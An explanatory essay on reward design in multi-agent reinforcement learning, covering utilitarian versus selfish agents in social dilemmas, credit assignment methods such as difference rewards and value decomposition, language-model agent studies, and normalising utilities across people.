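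- The anti-utilitarian agent's reward was minus the total.
- The malicious deontological agent earned 5 points for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in its previous game.
- The inequality agent earned more the further apart the two payoffs were.
- The aggressive agent earned 5 points whenever it defected.

There were nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one of every other type. The researchers trained each population for 30,000 episodes and repeated this 20 times. In every episode, each agent saw the last move of every other agent, picked a partner and played one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, so a popular agent could play several games per episode. Each agent had one neural network for picking partners and another for playing, and when playing it saw only its partner's last move. Throughout, agents picked a random partner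 10% of the time and made a random move 5% of the time.

By the end, about 70% of agents cooperated in the populations with a utilitarian or a kindness majority, more than in any other. Cooperation took longer to develop with a utilitarian majority, staying near 60% for the first 10,000 episodes. Ten of that population's 16 agents were utilitarian, deontological or kindness agents, which learned to cooperate almost always in every population, so most of the 70% came from the agents' own rewards rather than from any influence on others.

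The cooperation rate of the one selfish agent in that population fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Selfish and antisocial agents generally exploited prosocial ones and earned higher payoffs than they did. With a utilitarian majority, the worse-off player in each game averaged about 1.5 points, which was still among the best results. Mutual cooperation gives both players 3 points, so at most about half of the games can have ended that way.

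Eight equality agents had more influence on the selfish agent, which cooperated nearly 40% of the time in their population. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents' own cooperation rate of about 40%. But that rate alone would give a selfish agent no reason to cooperate, since defecting earns 1 point more against either move. A better explanation may be that equality agents, unlike utilitarian ones, have a reason to defect against an agent that defected in its last game, because they earn most when both players make the same move.

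The deontological agents earned the lowest payoffs, partly because of the partners they chose. When they formed the majority, they mostly picked anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, which then defected against them. Picking defectors reduced their risk of breaking their rule, which forbids defecting against cooperators. With 5% of moves random, an agent defects by accident in about 2.5% of its games. At 5 points per violation, the average penalty is 0.125 points per game against cooperators and zero against defectors. The deontological agents could have defected against the partners they picked without breaking the rule, but they cooperated anyway.

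Utilitarian agents have the opposite incentive. An agent that always cooperates produces a total of 6 with a cooperator and 4 with a defector, so its reward favours picking cooperators. This gives it some protection when it chooses its partner, but it can't turn away a selfish agent that picks it.

Partner choice can be enough to make selfish agents cooperate in a population with no other kind of agent. Anastassacos and colleagues tested such a population with the same payoffs and the same rates of random play. At first the agents defected against everyone. They then learned to pick recent cooperators and exploit them, and after about 5,000 episodes they began to defect against exploiters. After about 15,000 episodes most of them played tit-for-tat and cooperated. When partners were assigned at random, the agents learned only to defect.

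In the 2024 study, selfish agents still defected most of the time even when eight of the 16 agents were selfish. One possible reason is that the utilitarian, kindness and deontological agents cooperated with defectors, so a selfish agent could always find someone to exploit. If so, a few unconditional cooperators can prevent selfish agents from learning to cooperate with one another. The two studies don't establish this, because the 2024 populations also contained agents rewarded for defecting.

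### Which rewards survive selection

If many owners switch to selfish agents because those agents earn more, a reward function that leaves its agents with low payoffs will fall out of use, even if it raises total utility.

Suppose utilitarian agents always cooperate and selfish agents always defect. In the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating against either type. With random matching, the selfish agents therefore average 1 point more, however many agents of each type there are. Now suppose each agent is sure to meet its own type in a share a of its games and meets a random partner in the rest. In the first kind of game, utilitarian agents get 3 points and selfish ones get 2, so the utilitarian agents' average advantage is

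a × 1 − (1 − a) × 1 = 2a − 1

Utilitarian agents do better only if a is more than 1/2. With the payoffs from the population study, a has to be more than 1/3. These thresholds are also the smallest weights on a partner's payoff that make cooperation worthwhile in the same two games, because both depend on the cost of cooperating relative to the benefit to the partner.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let rewards evolve in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018). They drew groups of five from a population of 50 agents to play Cleanup and Harvest. A small neural network computed each agent's intrinsic reward from what every player had recently earned. The researchers copied and altered the networks of agents that scored well.

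When each agent had its own reward network and groups formed at random, the evolved rewards did not raise the group's total payoff in Cleanup and raised it only moderately in Harvest. Totals became very high when the researchers grouped the most cooperative agents together. They were also very high in random groups when all five players shared one reward network and the researchers selected these networks by the group's total payoff. Both methods require someone to control the grouping or the selection, which competing owners can't count on.

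The shared rewards also differed between games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' earnings rewarding, much as a utilitarian agent does. The Harvest reward was more complex, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too many apples.

Some social preferences can spread without such help. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) paired learners that repeatedly tried small changes to their strategies. A strategy gave the probability of cooperating after each combination of moves in the previous round. A selfish learner kept a change if the change raised its own payoff. The other kind of learner sometimes kept a change only if it raised the total payoff, and at other times only if it narrowed the gap between the two payoffs. It used the second test more often when the gap was larger.

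They compared several aims in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player pays a cost to give its partner a larger benefit:

| Learner's aim | Result against a selfish learner |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | Mostly mutual defection |
| Total only | Learner cooperates, partner defects |
| Equality only | Equal but low payoffs |
| Own payoff and equality | Much the same as two selfish learners |
| Total and equality | Mostly mutual cooperation |

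The combination works because each part corrects the other. When both players are defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. If its partner takes advantage, the gap between their payoffs grows, and the learner tries to reduce it instead. The learner then tends to settle on cooperating only with a cooperative partner, so the selfish partner does best by cooperating. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs.

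McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful learning rule spread through a population. Selfish learning won if payoffs were compared after fewer than about 20 attempted changes of strategy. If they were compared after about 60 attempts, the combined rule could take over from a starting share of one in a thousand. The result was similar in most of their other games. The exceptions were games in which selfish learners already reached a high total but divided it unequally, because selection on average payoffs doesn't penalise inequality.

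This result favors mixed rewards but not rewarding agents with the total alone. With the same cost and benefit, a learner that values only the total gets −1 against a selfish partner, which gets 2. Two such learners get 1 each, and two selfish ones usually get about 0. Selfish learning therefore does better against both types, so selection would remove the utilitarian rule.

The researchers also studied how people learn, using an earlier experiment in which participants unknowingly played against one of two computer programs. Participants would have earned the most against either program by cooperating in every round. Their cooperation rose from 31% to 85% against a generous program but ended at 33% against one that took most of the gains. People seem willing to earn less to avoid an unfair split, which would make them harder to exploit than a utilitarian agent.

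The discussion so far concerns pairs of agents. In a larger group, each agent has less influence on the others, and withholding cooperation from a defector also hurts everyone else.

### Hundreds of language-model agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that group size made a large difference to selection among strategies written by language models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Some prompts asked for a selfish approach and others for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial". The same model then turned each strategy into code, which made it practical to run large groups.

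Each game lasted 20 rounds, and agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, the pot was doubled. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the common pool game, agents harvested a resource that shrank if they took too much.

To simulate selection, the researchers gave 512 users a model and an attitude each. Users who met a more successful peer were more likely to copy that peer's choices. After 2,000 generations of play and copying, the averages over 100 runs were:

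| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare here is the total payoff, rescaled so that 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% the highest. The researchers suggest that small groups do better because some consist entirely of collective agents, and these groups earn enough to attract imitators. If half the population is collective, one in 16 random groups of four will be entirely collective, but practically no group of 64 will. A contributor also loses more in a large group, because each unit put into the doubled pot returns half a unit to the giver in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64.

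The collective agents were not utilitarian, however. In the public goods game, a utilitarian agent would always contribute. The typical collective strategy from Claude or GPT contributed only if at least one of the three other players had just contributed, and Gemini's typically required all three. In the collective risk game, the total is highest when exactly half the group contributes, but collective agents often contributed when their contributions were no longer needed.

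The strategies also came from prompts, and no model learned from its payoffs. The experiment therefore shows how several versions of concern for the group fare under imitation, and strict concern for total utility could fare better or worse. But conditional cooperators became less common in groups of 64, so unconditional cooperators would probably have declined faster.

### Moral choices at a cost

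Many language models give up payoffs for moral reasons, though unreliably, when they have not been trained or instructed to be selfish. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* tested nine models from 2025 or earlier in MoralSim, a framework that presents the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game as business decisions, such as whether to report earnings honestly to a partner, respect users' privacy or use a cleaner production process. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal. Each model played against one opponent that always cooperated and another that always defected.

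The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% to 76.3%, and every model cooperated more in the moral settings than in a neutral version of the games:

| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral settings | Payoff score, moral settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 91.5% |

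The payoff score is 100% for always making the most profitable choice and 0% for always making the least profitable one. Defecting is always more profitable in these games, so the score is almost exactly 100% minus the cooperation rate. It shows how much payoff the models gave up by cooperating but adds no independent evidence about how they weighed that loss.

Simulations that vary the stakes give better evidence. All nine models acted less morally when a low payoff could end the simulation early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded most to its opponent's behaviour and tended to defect against an opponent that always defected. GPT-4o remained relatively cooperative against different opponents, as a utilitarian agent might.

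A moral choice in MoralSim does not always raise the players' total, though. In the privacy version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a firm that violates privacy alone takes 75% of new users and leaves its rival 25%, so the two firms together gain as many users as they would if both respected privacy. An agent trained on the firms' total would have no reason to avoid being the only violator, because the harm falls on users whose losses are not in the payoffs. A high score therefore shows some willingness to accept a lower payoff for moral reasons, which is different from maximising the total.

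### Varying the mix of agents

The 2024 populations don't show the effect of utilitarian agents alone, because they always included seven other types besides the selfish agents. A clearer test would use only selfish and utilitarian agents and vary the number of utilitarian ones from 1 to 15 out of 16. With random matching and the same payoffs, selfish agents should average about 1 point more per game than utilitarian agents at every mix. Researchers could then let agents choose partners, and in another version also refuse them. If utilitarian agents met one another often enough to earn as much as selfish agents, they could protect themselves by avoiding defectors, without needing to retaliate.

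An experiment could also test whether the weakness comes from the reward or from how agents learn from it. Some of the utilitarian agents could use an algorithm that predicts how partners will respond to retaliation, while keeping total utility as their reward. If they then retaliated and selfish partners became cooperative, independent learning would be the main problem. If selfish partners instead learned to hold out until the retaliation stopped, Bernheim and Stark's worry would apply, and a better learning algorithm would not remove it.

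Researchers could let owners copy the reward functions of agents with higher payoffs, in groups of two, four and 16. The options should include the total alone, the total combined with fairness, and the total with a fixed rule for retaliation. If only the last two survived, a designer who wanted a high total in a competitive population would have a strong reason not to reward agents with the total alone.

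## Can an agent learn its own effect from a shared total?

An owner who controls every agent has no selfish rivals to worry about, but the agents still have to learn from the total. Yang and colleagues doubted that a single global reward would work in large populations. The total depends on what everyone did, so an agent that sees it rise can't tell whether its own action was responsible.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much one agent's action contributed to a shared result. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes this from an older problem with a similar name, that of working out which of an agent's own past actions led to a later reward. Agents in games such as Cleanup face both problems at once.

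### Signal and noise in a public goods game

Suppose n agents play a public goods game in which each has one coin to contribute or keep, and the organiser multiplies the pot by m. A contributed coin raises the total by m − 1, which is the signal an agent has to detect.

The noise comes from the other agents. If each of the other n − 1 contributes at random half the time, the total varies from round to round with a standard deviation of

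(m − 1) × √(n − 1) / 2

Dividing the signal by the noise gives 2 / √(n − 1). The multiplier cancels out, so raising it doesn't make the signal easier to detect.

The number of rounds an agent needs grows with the square of the noise. Suppose it contributes half the time and compares its average reward after contributing with its average after keeping the coin. For the true difference to be twice its standard error, the agent needs 4(n − 1) rounds:

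| Agents | Signal divided by noise | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 16 |
| 101 | 0.2 | 400 |
| 1,001 | 0.06 | 4,000 |

A group of 101 therefore needs 25 times as many rounds as a group of five, though all the agents can learn from the same rounds.

By contrast, a selfish agent can learn to keep its coin within a few rounds. With 101 agents and a doubled pot, contributing costs it about 0.98 of a coin, while the noise in its own payoff is only about 0.1. This fits Willis and colleagues' suggestion that a larger personal stake helps an agent recognise the effect of its own actions.

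There is a limit to how far a better algorithm can reduce the number of trials. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng consider n agents that each have two actions, one of which earns a point. The learner sees only the total score, which has n + 1 possible values, so k trials can produce at most (n + 1)^k different records. But there are 2^n possible sets of right actions to tell apart. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of trials must grow almost in proportion to n. For 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, their formula gives a minimum of about 2,800 days.

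If the learner sees each agent's reward separately, the number of trials can grow with the logarithm of the number of agents instead, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 only doubles the trials. This requires each agent to directly affect only a few neighbours, which is plausible for traffic lights but false in the public goods game. A designer who calculates the total usually has the separate rewards already. Giving them to the learner as data, while still aiming for the highest total, can greatly reduce the number of trials needed.

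### Lazy agents

In some teams trained on a shared reward, one agent does the work and another does almost nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, named this the "lazy agent" problem and credited their example to a 2016 doctoral thesis by Hausknecht. Two football-playing agents share a reward for each goal. If the better one scores with 30% of its shots and the worse one with 10%, the team loses an average of 0.2 goals each time the worse one shoots instead of passing to its teammate for a shot. The worse agent therefore learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice that might have made it a good striker.

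Sunehag and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained two agents as one centralised learner. Once one agent had a useful policy, the other's exploration interfered with it and lowered the team's reward. Agents that learn independently have a related problem, because they receive rewards for teammates' actions that they can't see.

A lazy agent and a free rider in a social dilemma both fail to contribute, but for different reasons. A selfish agent gains by keeping its coin in the public goods game, whereas a utilitarian agent that does so gets a lower reward than it could have had. Rewarding the lazy agent for helping would add an incentive it already has. Hughes and colleagues say that simply optimising the group's reward is ineffective in social dilemmas because of the lazy agent problem. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that stands idle receives the same shared reward as the one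 cleaning the river.

Idleness is a failure only if the agent could raise the total by doing something else. In the Commons Harvest experiments of Willis and colleagues, the group would have collected more if six of the seven agents had stayed idle.

### Difference rewards

The most direct remedy is to reward each agent with the difference it made. If G(a) is the total when the agents choose the combination of actions a, agent i's difference reward is

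D_i = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by a default)

In the public goods game, the default can be keeping the coin. The other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, which removes the noise for a group of any size. D_i is then m − 1 when the agent contributes and 0 when it doesn't.

The agent's best action stays the same, because the second term doesn't depend on what the agent does. If switching actions raises the total by 3, it also raises the difference reward by 3. For the same reason, difference rewards preserve every equilibrium, including the worse ones that utilitarian agents can settle on.

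In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested an early version with 168 agents. Each week, every agent picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth x × e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors and close to zero when the bar is packed. The best arrangement keeps six nights at six agents each by sending the other 132 to the seventh.

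The researchers compared three rewards. One was the shared total, another was the difference reward, and the third divided each night's value equally among its visitors, much as a selfish payoff would. In a typical run, the week's total after 2,000 weeks was:

| Reward | Total |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 |
| Shared total | 6.01 |
| Equal share of the night's value | 3.25 |

The shared total eventually led the agents to the best result, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. When only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long. Agents that each received an equal share of their night's value never reached the best result. Under that reward, a seventh visitor still receives about 0.31 despite slightly lowering the night's value, while its difference reward would be about −0.03.

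To calculate a difference reward, the designer has to know what the total would have been if the agent had acted differently. That was easy in the bar example, where the formula was known and each agent needed only the attendance on its own night. It is harder when consequences unfold over time, because the designer needs a good model or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built such a simulator. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire that spreads partly at random. After each step, the program replays the step without one agent's intervention and rewards that agent for the burning it prevented. Both versions use the same random numbers, so the agent isn't rewarded for a lucky change in the fire. In a test under earlier rules, using different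 random numbers made the variance of this reward 934 times larger.

Moghaddasi trained the agents eight times with each reward and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score combines how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better:

| Reward | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | 20.9% |
| Reward for treating cells in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |

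The difference reward beat both other rewards in all eight paired runs. Its advantage over the shared reward grew to about ten percentage points when ground crews had to carry their own water and could start firebreaks from burned ground.

Moghaddasi's reward covers only one step at a time, which weakens the guarantee that the best action stays the same. An agent that builds a firebreak gets no credit for the burning it prevents ten steps later. In principle, an agent could also earn more by letting a fire grow before fighting it, since a larger fire leaves more burning to prevent. The burn scores suggest that this was not a serious problem here, but a designer would need to check for it elsewhere.

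### Value decomposition

Sunehag and colleagues looked for a method that needs no simulator. They gave each agent its own network, which estimates a value Q_i from what that agent has seen and the action it takes. The training algorithm adds these values together and corrects all the networks so that the sum predicts the shared reward:

Q_total ≈ Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

All agents receive the same shared total as their reward. Each agent's value comes to reflect the part of the total that its own observations and actions help predict. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network.

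The researchers compared this method with independent learners and centralised learners on seven two-player tasks, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes for each. In one task, Fetch, the team earned 3 points when either agent picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back. The networks learned to separate these events, and one agent's value rose just before that agent delivered an object. Value decomposition did much better overall than either alternative. But in the version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, it produced a lazy agent unless the two agents shared network weights.

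The sum fits the public goods game exactly, because each coin adds the same amount whatever the others do. It fits the Stag Hunt badly, as in the five-agent hunt described earlier, where an agent whose partners act at random adds less to the total on average by hunting than by taking the safe option. Separate values fitted to data from random play will therefore be higher for the safe option, however much data there is, and the group will not reach the best total.

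Later methods don't require the joint value to be the sum of the agents' own values. QMIX, for example, requires only that the joint value never falls when an agent's own value rises, as *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains. But an agent's ranking of its actions still can't depend on what the others are choosing at that moment, and in a Stag Hunt the best action depends on those choices.

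### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Value decomposition is one of the methods in which agents train together but act separately. During training, the algorithm can use information that no single agent has, such as the whole map and everyone's actions. Many of these methods give this information to a critic, a network that predicts future reward and helps improve the agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on what it can observe.

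A critic can also estimate credit. In COMA, a 2018 method, the critic predicts the team's future reward for each action an agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus the average prediction across all its possible actions, weighted by how often it chooses each one. For example, if the critic predicts 8 for spraying water and 5 for waiting, and the agent does each half the time, its credit for spraying is 8 − 6.5 = 1.5.

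Moghaddasi tested a critic of this kind on the wildfire task, and it led to a burn score of 27.0%, no better than the 26.6% for the shared reward. Four of these critics predicted the team's future reward well, accounting for 91% to 95% of its variation. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large, depending on how many replays went into the comparison. Most of the variation in the team's reward came from the fire, so a critic could predict the reward accurately while being badly wrong about one agent's effect.

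Half of the policies trained with this critic had stopped learning because of a limit on their outputs, but removing the limit didn't help. The agents with the shared reward also had a critic with information about the whole fire, so the experiment is evidence against this way of learning credit, not against centralised training in general.

### Teams of language models

Teams of language models often learn from one reward for a joint answer, and they have the same difficulties. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents, which contribute little and rely on the others, as a persistent problem in both older systems and language-model teams.

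*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies teams in which every agent answers a school mathematics problem and a router submits one of the answers, which is the only one graded. Under shared reward, every agent gets that grade, including those whose answers weren't submitted. The alternative, a kind of difference reward, subtracts from the grade an estimate of what the team would have scored without the agent.

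Subtracting from the shared reward any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own answer leaves the agent's average training update unchanged, so the subtraction can help only by reducing noise. Before training, it reduced the noise for one kind of agent to 41% of the shared reward's noise with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine.

With three agents, the lower noise brought no benefit. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward and by 3.3 and 3.4 points with two contribution signals, too small a gap to separate them. The nine-agent teams gave a clearer result. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, at three learning rates:

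| Learning rate | Shared reward | Contribution signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +8.3 |

The agent with the contribution signal did better in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of these rates, four of the ten agents with shared reward became much worse than before training, while none of the agents with the contribution signal did. This is good evidence about noise but little evidence about cooperation, because the agents never saw one another's work and the router picked answers at random.

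Other designers use the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) adds a Shapley-style credit to the shared reward because that reward alone cannot separate the agents' contributions. The amount of computation grows quickly, since nine agents can form 512 groups and 20 can form more than a million. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), even methods that only sample these groups become impractical at the team sizes used in industry.

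There is little recent evidence about larger groups. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that drones did better with individual rewards than with a shared one, and that the effect of poor credit assignment became more apparent as the network grew. The teams of eight firefighters and nine language models are small, and the 1999 experiment with 168 agents remains a more direct test of the shared total at scale.

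### What more data can and cannot fix

Noise is the part of the problem that more data can fix, as the bar experiment showed, but only if the learning algorithm uses the data. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.01, the rate Tennant and colleagues used, mostly averages over its last few hundred rewards. In the public goods game with random partners and no discounting, it would rank its two actions wrongly about 2% of the time in a group of 101 and about 26% of the time in a group of 1,001, however long it trained. Lowering the learning rate over time would fix this.

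Extra rounds also don't help an agent that has stopped exploring. The weaker footballer could play a million more matches and never learn how well it would shoot after practice. And when a group has settled on a worse equilibrium, agents with accurate estimates still have no reason to leave it, because none of them can improve the total alone.

Even if the agents knew every rule and probability in advance, their best joint plan could still be hard to compute. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which first appeared at a conference in 2000, shows that when two or more agents share a reward but each see only part of the situation, finding the best joint plan for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete. The problem is therefore among the hardest whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial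 time. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that solving it may take double exponential time in practice.

Suppose an agent has two actions and makes one of two observations after each step. A plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations, so there are 128 possible plans for three steps and about 2 billion for five. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10^18 joint plans for five steps. A single agent can condense its observations into one estimate of the situation, but a member of a team generally can't, because its best action also depends on what the others have seen.

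This is a worst-case result, and many real tasks are easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is only NP-complete if the agents' movements and observations don't affect one another and the agents together see everything. The difficulty comes from the goal and the missing information, so a difference reward doesn't remove it. It also isn't a reason to prefer selfish agents, since a designer who wants the highest total has the same problem whatever reward the agents receive.

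### Testing a shared total at scale

A convincing test would begin with the linear public goods game, where the best total is known and noise is the only obstacle. Researchers could train groups of 5, 25, 101 and 401 agents on the shared total, and matching groups on the difference reward, using a learning rate that falls over time. If the shared total works at scale, both should reach the same result, and the extra training time the shared total needs should grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents. If the larger groups trained on the shared total level off below the best total, longer training alone will not be enough.

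The comparison should count computing time as well as rounds of play. If each difference reward needs its own replay, four rounds with 101 agents take 408 simulated rounds in all, about as many as the 400 that the shared total needs. The difference reward's advantage is therefore largest when real experience is hard to get or when the designer can calculate the reward from a formula instead of running replays.

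A second stage could use a game like Cleanup, where agents see only part of the map. Researchers could replace each trained agent in turn with one that does nothing. If the total doesn't fall, they could freeze the other agents' policies and train the replaced agent alone, still on the shared total. If it then learns to raise the total, it was lazy, and its failure came from learning alongside the others. If it still can't raise the total after plenty of exploration, it may already be doing the best it can with what it sees, or the group may be stuck at an equilibrium that no agent can improve on alone.

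## What is added up, and whose utility counts

Better credit assignment helps agents raise the total the designer has defined, but it doesn't ensure that this total is worth raising. In the games discussed so far, the total was a sum of payoffs in one unit, taken from a table nobody had reason to falsify, for a fixed list of players. Outside such games, a designer has to choose the unit, check that reported utilities are accurate, decide whether an even distribution matters, and decide whose utility to include.

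### One player's points, ten times larger

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tennant and colleagues, suppose the row player's owner records profits in dimes while the column player's owner records them in dollars. Every payoff to the row player is then 10 times larger, and the totals become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 30 + 3 = 33 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| **Row defects** | 40 + 1 = 41 | 20 + 2 = 22 |

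Selfish agents play as before, since 40 is still more than 30 and 20 is more than 10. Two utilitarian agents no longer both cooperate. The row player raises the total by 8 by defecting, and the column player raises it by 19 by cooperating, whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, the row player defects and the column player cooperates, and both agents earn their highest reward.

As with the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, any factor above 2 has the same effect as a factor of 10.

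If the factor comes only from recording payoffs in different units, the designer should convert dimes to dollars, and the problem disappears. But the same payoff table could also describe a game in which the row player's points stand for hours of pain and the column player's for minutes of waiting, and then a utilitarian would accept the result.

Nozick turned the second case into an objection in 1974. He imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more utility from any sacrifice other people make than those people lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick utility monsters and experience machines* (2019) reprints the passage. The row player is a small utility monster, because it gains 10 points from an act that reduces its partner's score by 2.

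One reply is that nobody can really picture a utility monster. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives, but added that a very large number of ordinary lives would raise the same difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think that artificial minds could make such a being less fanciful. A mind running on fast hardware might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and its designers could remove the boredom that limits human pleasure. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary". They also argue that most other moral views face the problem to some degree, since those views would also give a being that benefits enormously from a scarce resource a strong claim to it.

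### Putting utilities on a common scale

A more radical response is to deny that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's. According to *Welfare Economics*, most economists since the 1930s have followed Lionel Robbins in holding that no one can see into another person's mind, so such comparisons are impossible or at least unscientific.

This would rule out much more than the sum. Bailey (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, points out that egalitarians also need comparisons, because without them they can't say that the rich and the poor are unequal or identify the worst-off person. The fairness terms in the mixed rewards also require them. The Pareto criterion doesn't require comparisons, but it doesn't rank outcomes when one person gains and another loses. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, it ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection but doesn't rank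 mutual cooperation against exploitation.

Some theorists therefore look for a reasonable way to set the scales. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines methods that stretch or shrink each person's utilities until some statistic is the same for everyone:

| Method | What becomes equal |
|---|---|
| Range, or "zero-one" | The gap between the best and worst options |
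| Max-mean | The gap between the best option and the average |
| Mean-min | The gap between the average option and the worst |
| Variance | The average squared distance from the mean |

Any of these would undo the factor of 10. Under range normalisation, for example, both players' payoffs become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Mutual cooperation then totals 4/3 and exploitation totals 1, so utilitarian agents cooperate again. They would do so even if the row player really had ten times as much at stake.

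Whether that is a fault depends on what the method is for. Someone might claim that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart, which is a strong claim about people's lives. Someone else might admit that the monster gains more but think it unfair for one individual to have so much influence. A third person might hold that there is no fact about how utilities compare, but that people still need an even-handed way to reach a decision.

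Normalisation methods can give very different results. Suppose there are ten options. Ada considers one of them terrible (0) and the other nine fine (1), while Bo considers one wonderful (1) and the other nine dull (0). Their scales are mirror images, so there seems to be no reason for either to count for more. But Ada's best option is only 0.1 above her average and Bo's is 0.9 above his, so max-mean normalisation gives Ada nine times Bo's weight. Mean-min normalisation gives Bo nine times Ada's weight.

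Range normalisation treats Ada and Bo alike, but it can favour people who sort everything into two groups. Suppose Cy rates five options 0 and five options 1. Di rates one option 0, one option 1, four options 0.45 and four options 0.55. Their ranges are equal, so in a choice between two of Di's eight middling options, Cy's preference, if he has one, is at least ten times as strong as hers. Variance normalisation multiplies Di's scale by about 2.2 relative to Cy's, which lowers that minimum ratio to about 4.6. The paper tentatively prefers variance normalisation for reasons of this kind, and because it best fits the idea that everyone should have an "equal say".

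The same methods apply to a person who is uncertain between moral theories, and here the flaw in range normalisation is easier to see. In the paper's example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories are given the same range, lying is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she has to tell the truth. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) met this problem of trading off incomparable reward functions when they trained agents to act on several moral theories at once, and they list it among the technical complications in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*.

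A designer also has to choose which options to include when calculating the range or variance. Normalising within each decision makes a person's choice of lunch count as much as their choice of surgery. It can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in three separate decisions. Normalising across every decision a person might face avoids both problems, but someone has to estimate how likely each decision is and what is at stake in it. Normalising this way for learning agents means scaling payoffs across all the games they may play instead of one game at a time.

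Shulman and Bostrom object to equal-say methods in general. Such methods could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind, and they ignore the feelings people ordinarily use to judge how strong a desire is. They also give powerful agents with good alternatives no more weight than agents without any, so the powerful agents may refuse to take part. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives an example in which variance normalisation leaves one player expecting to lose from a compromise. Setting weights by bargaining power would keep such a player in the compromise, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes "perilously close" to "might makes right".

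### A common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit outside people's utilities instead of using the spread of those utilities. If a good such as coins is worth the same to a person however much they already have of everything, that person's utility can be written so that t extra coins always add t. If this is true of everyone, coins are a common unit, and a utility difference of 3 is worth 3 coins to each person. The unit can also be something less tangible than coins, as long as adding it to two situations never changes how anyone ranks them.

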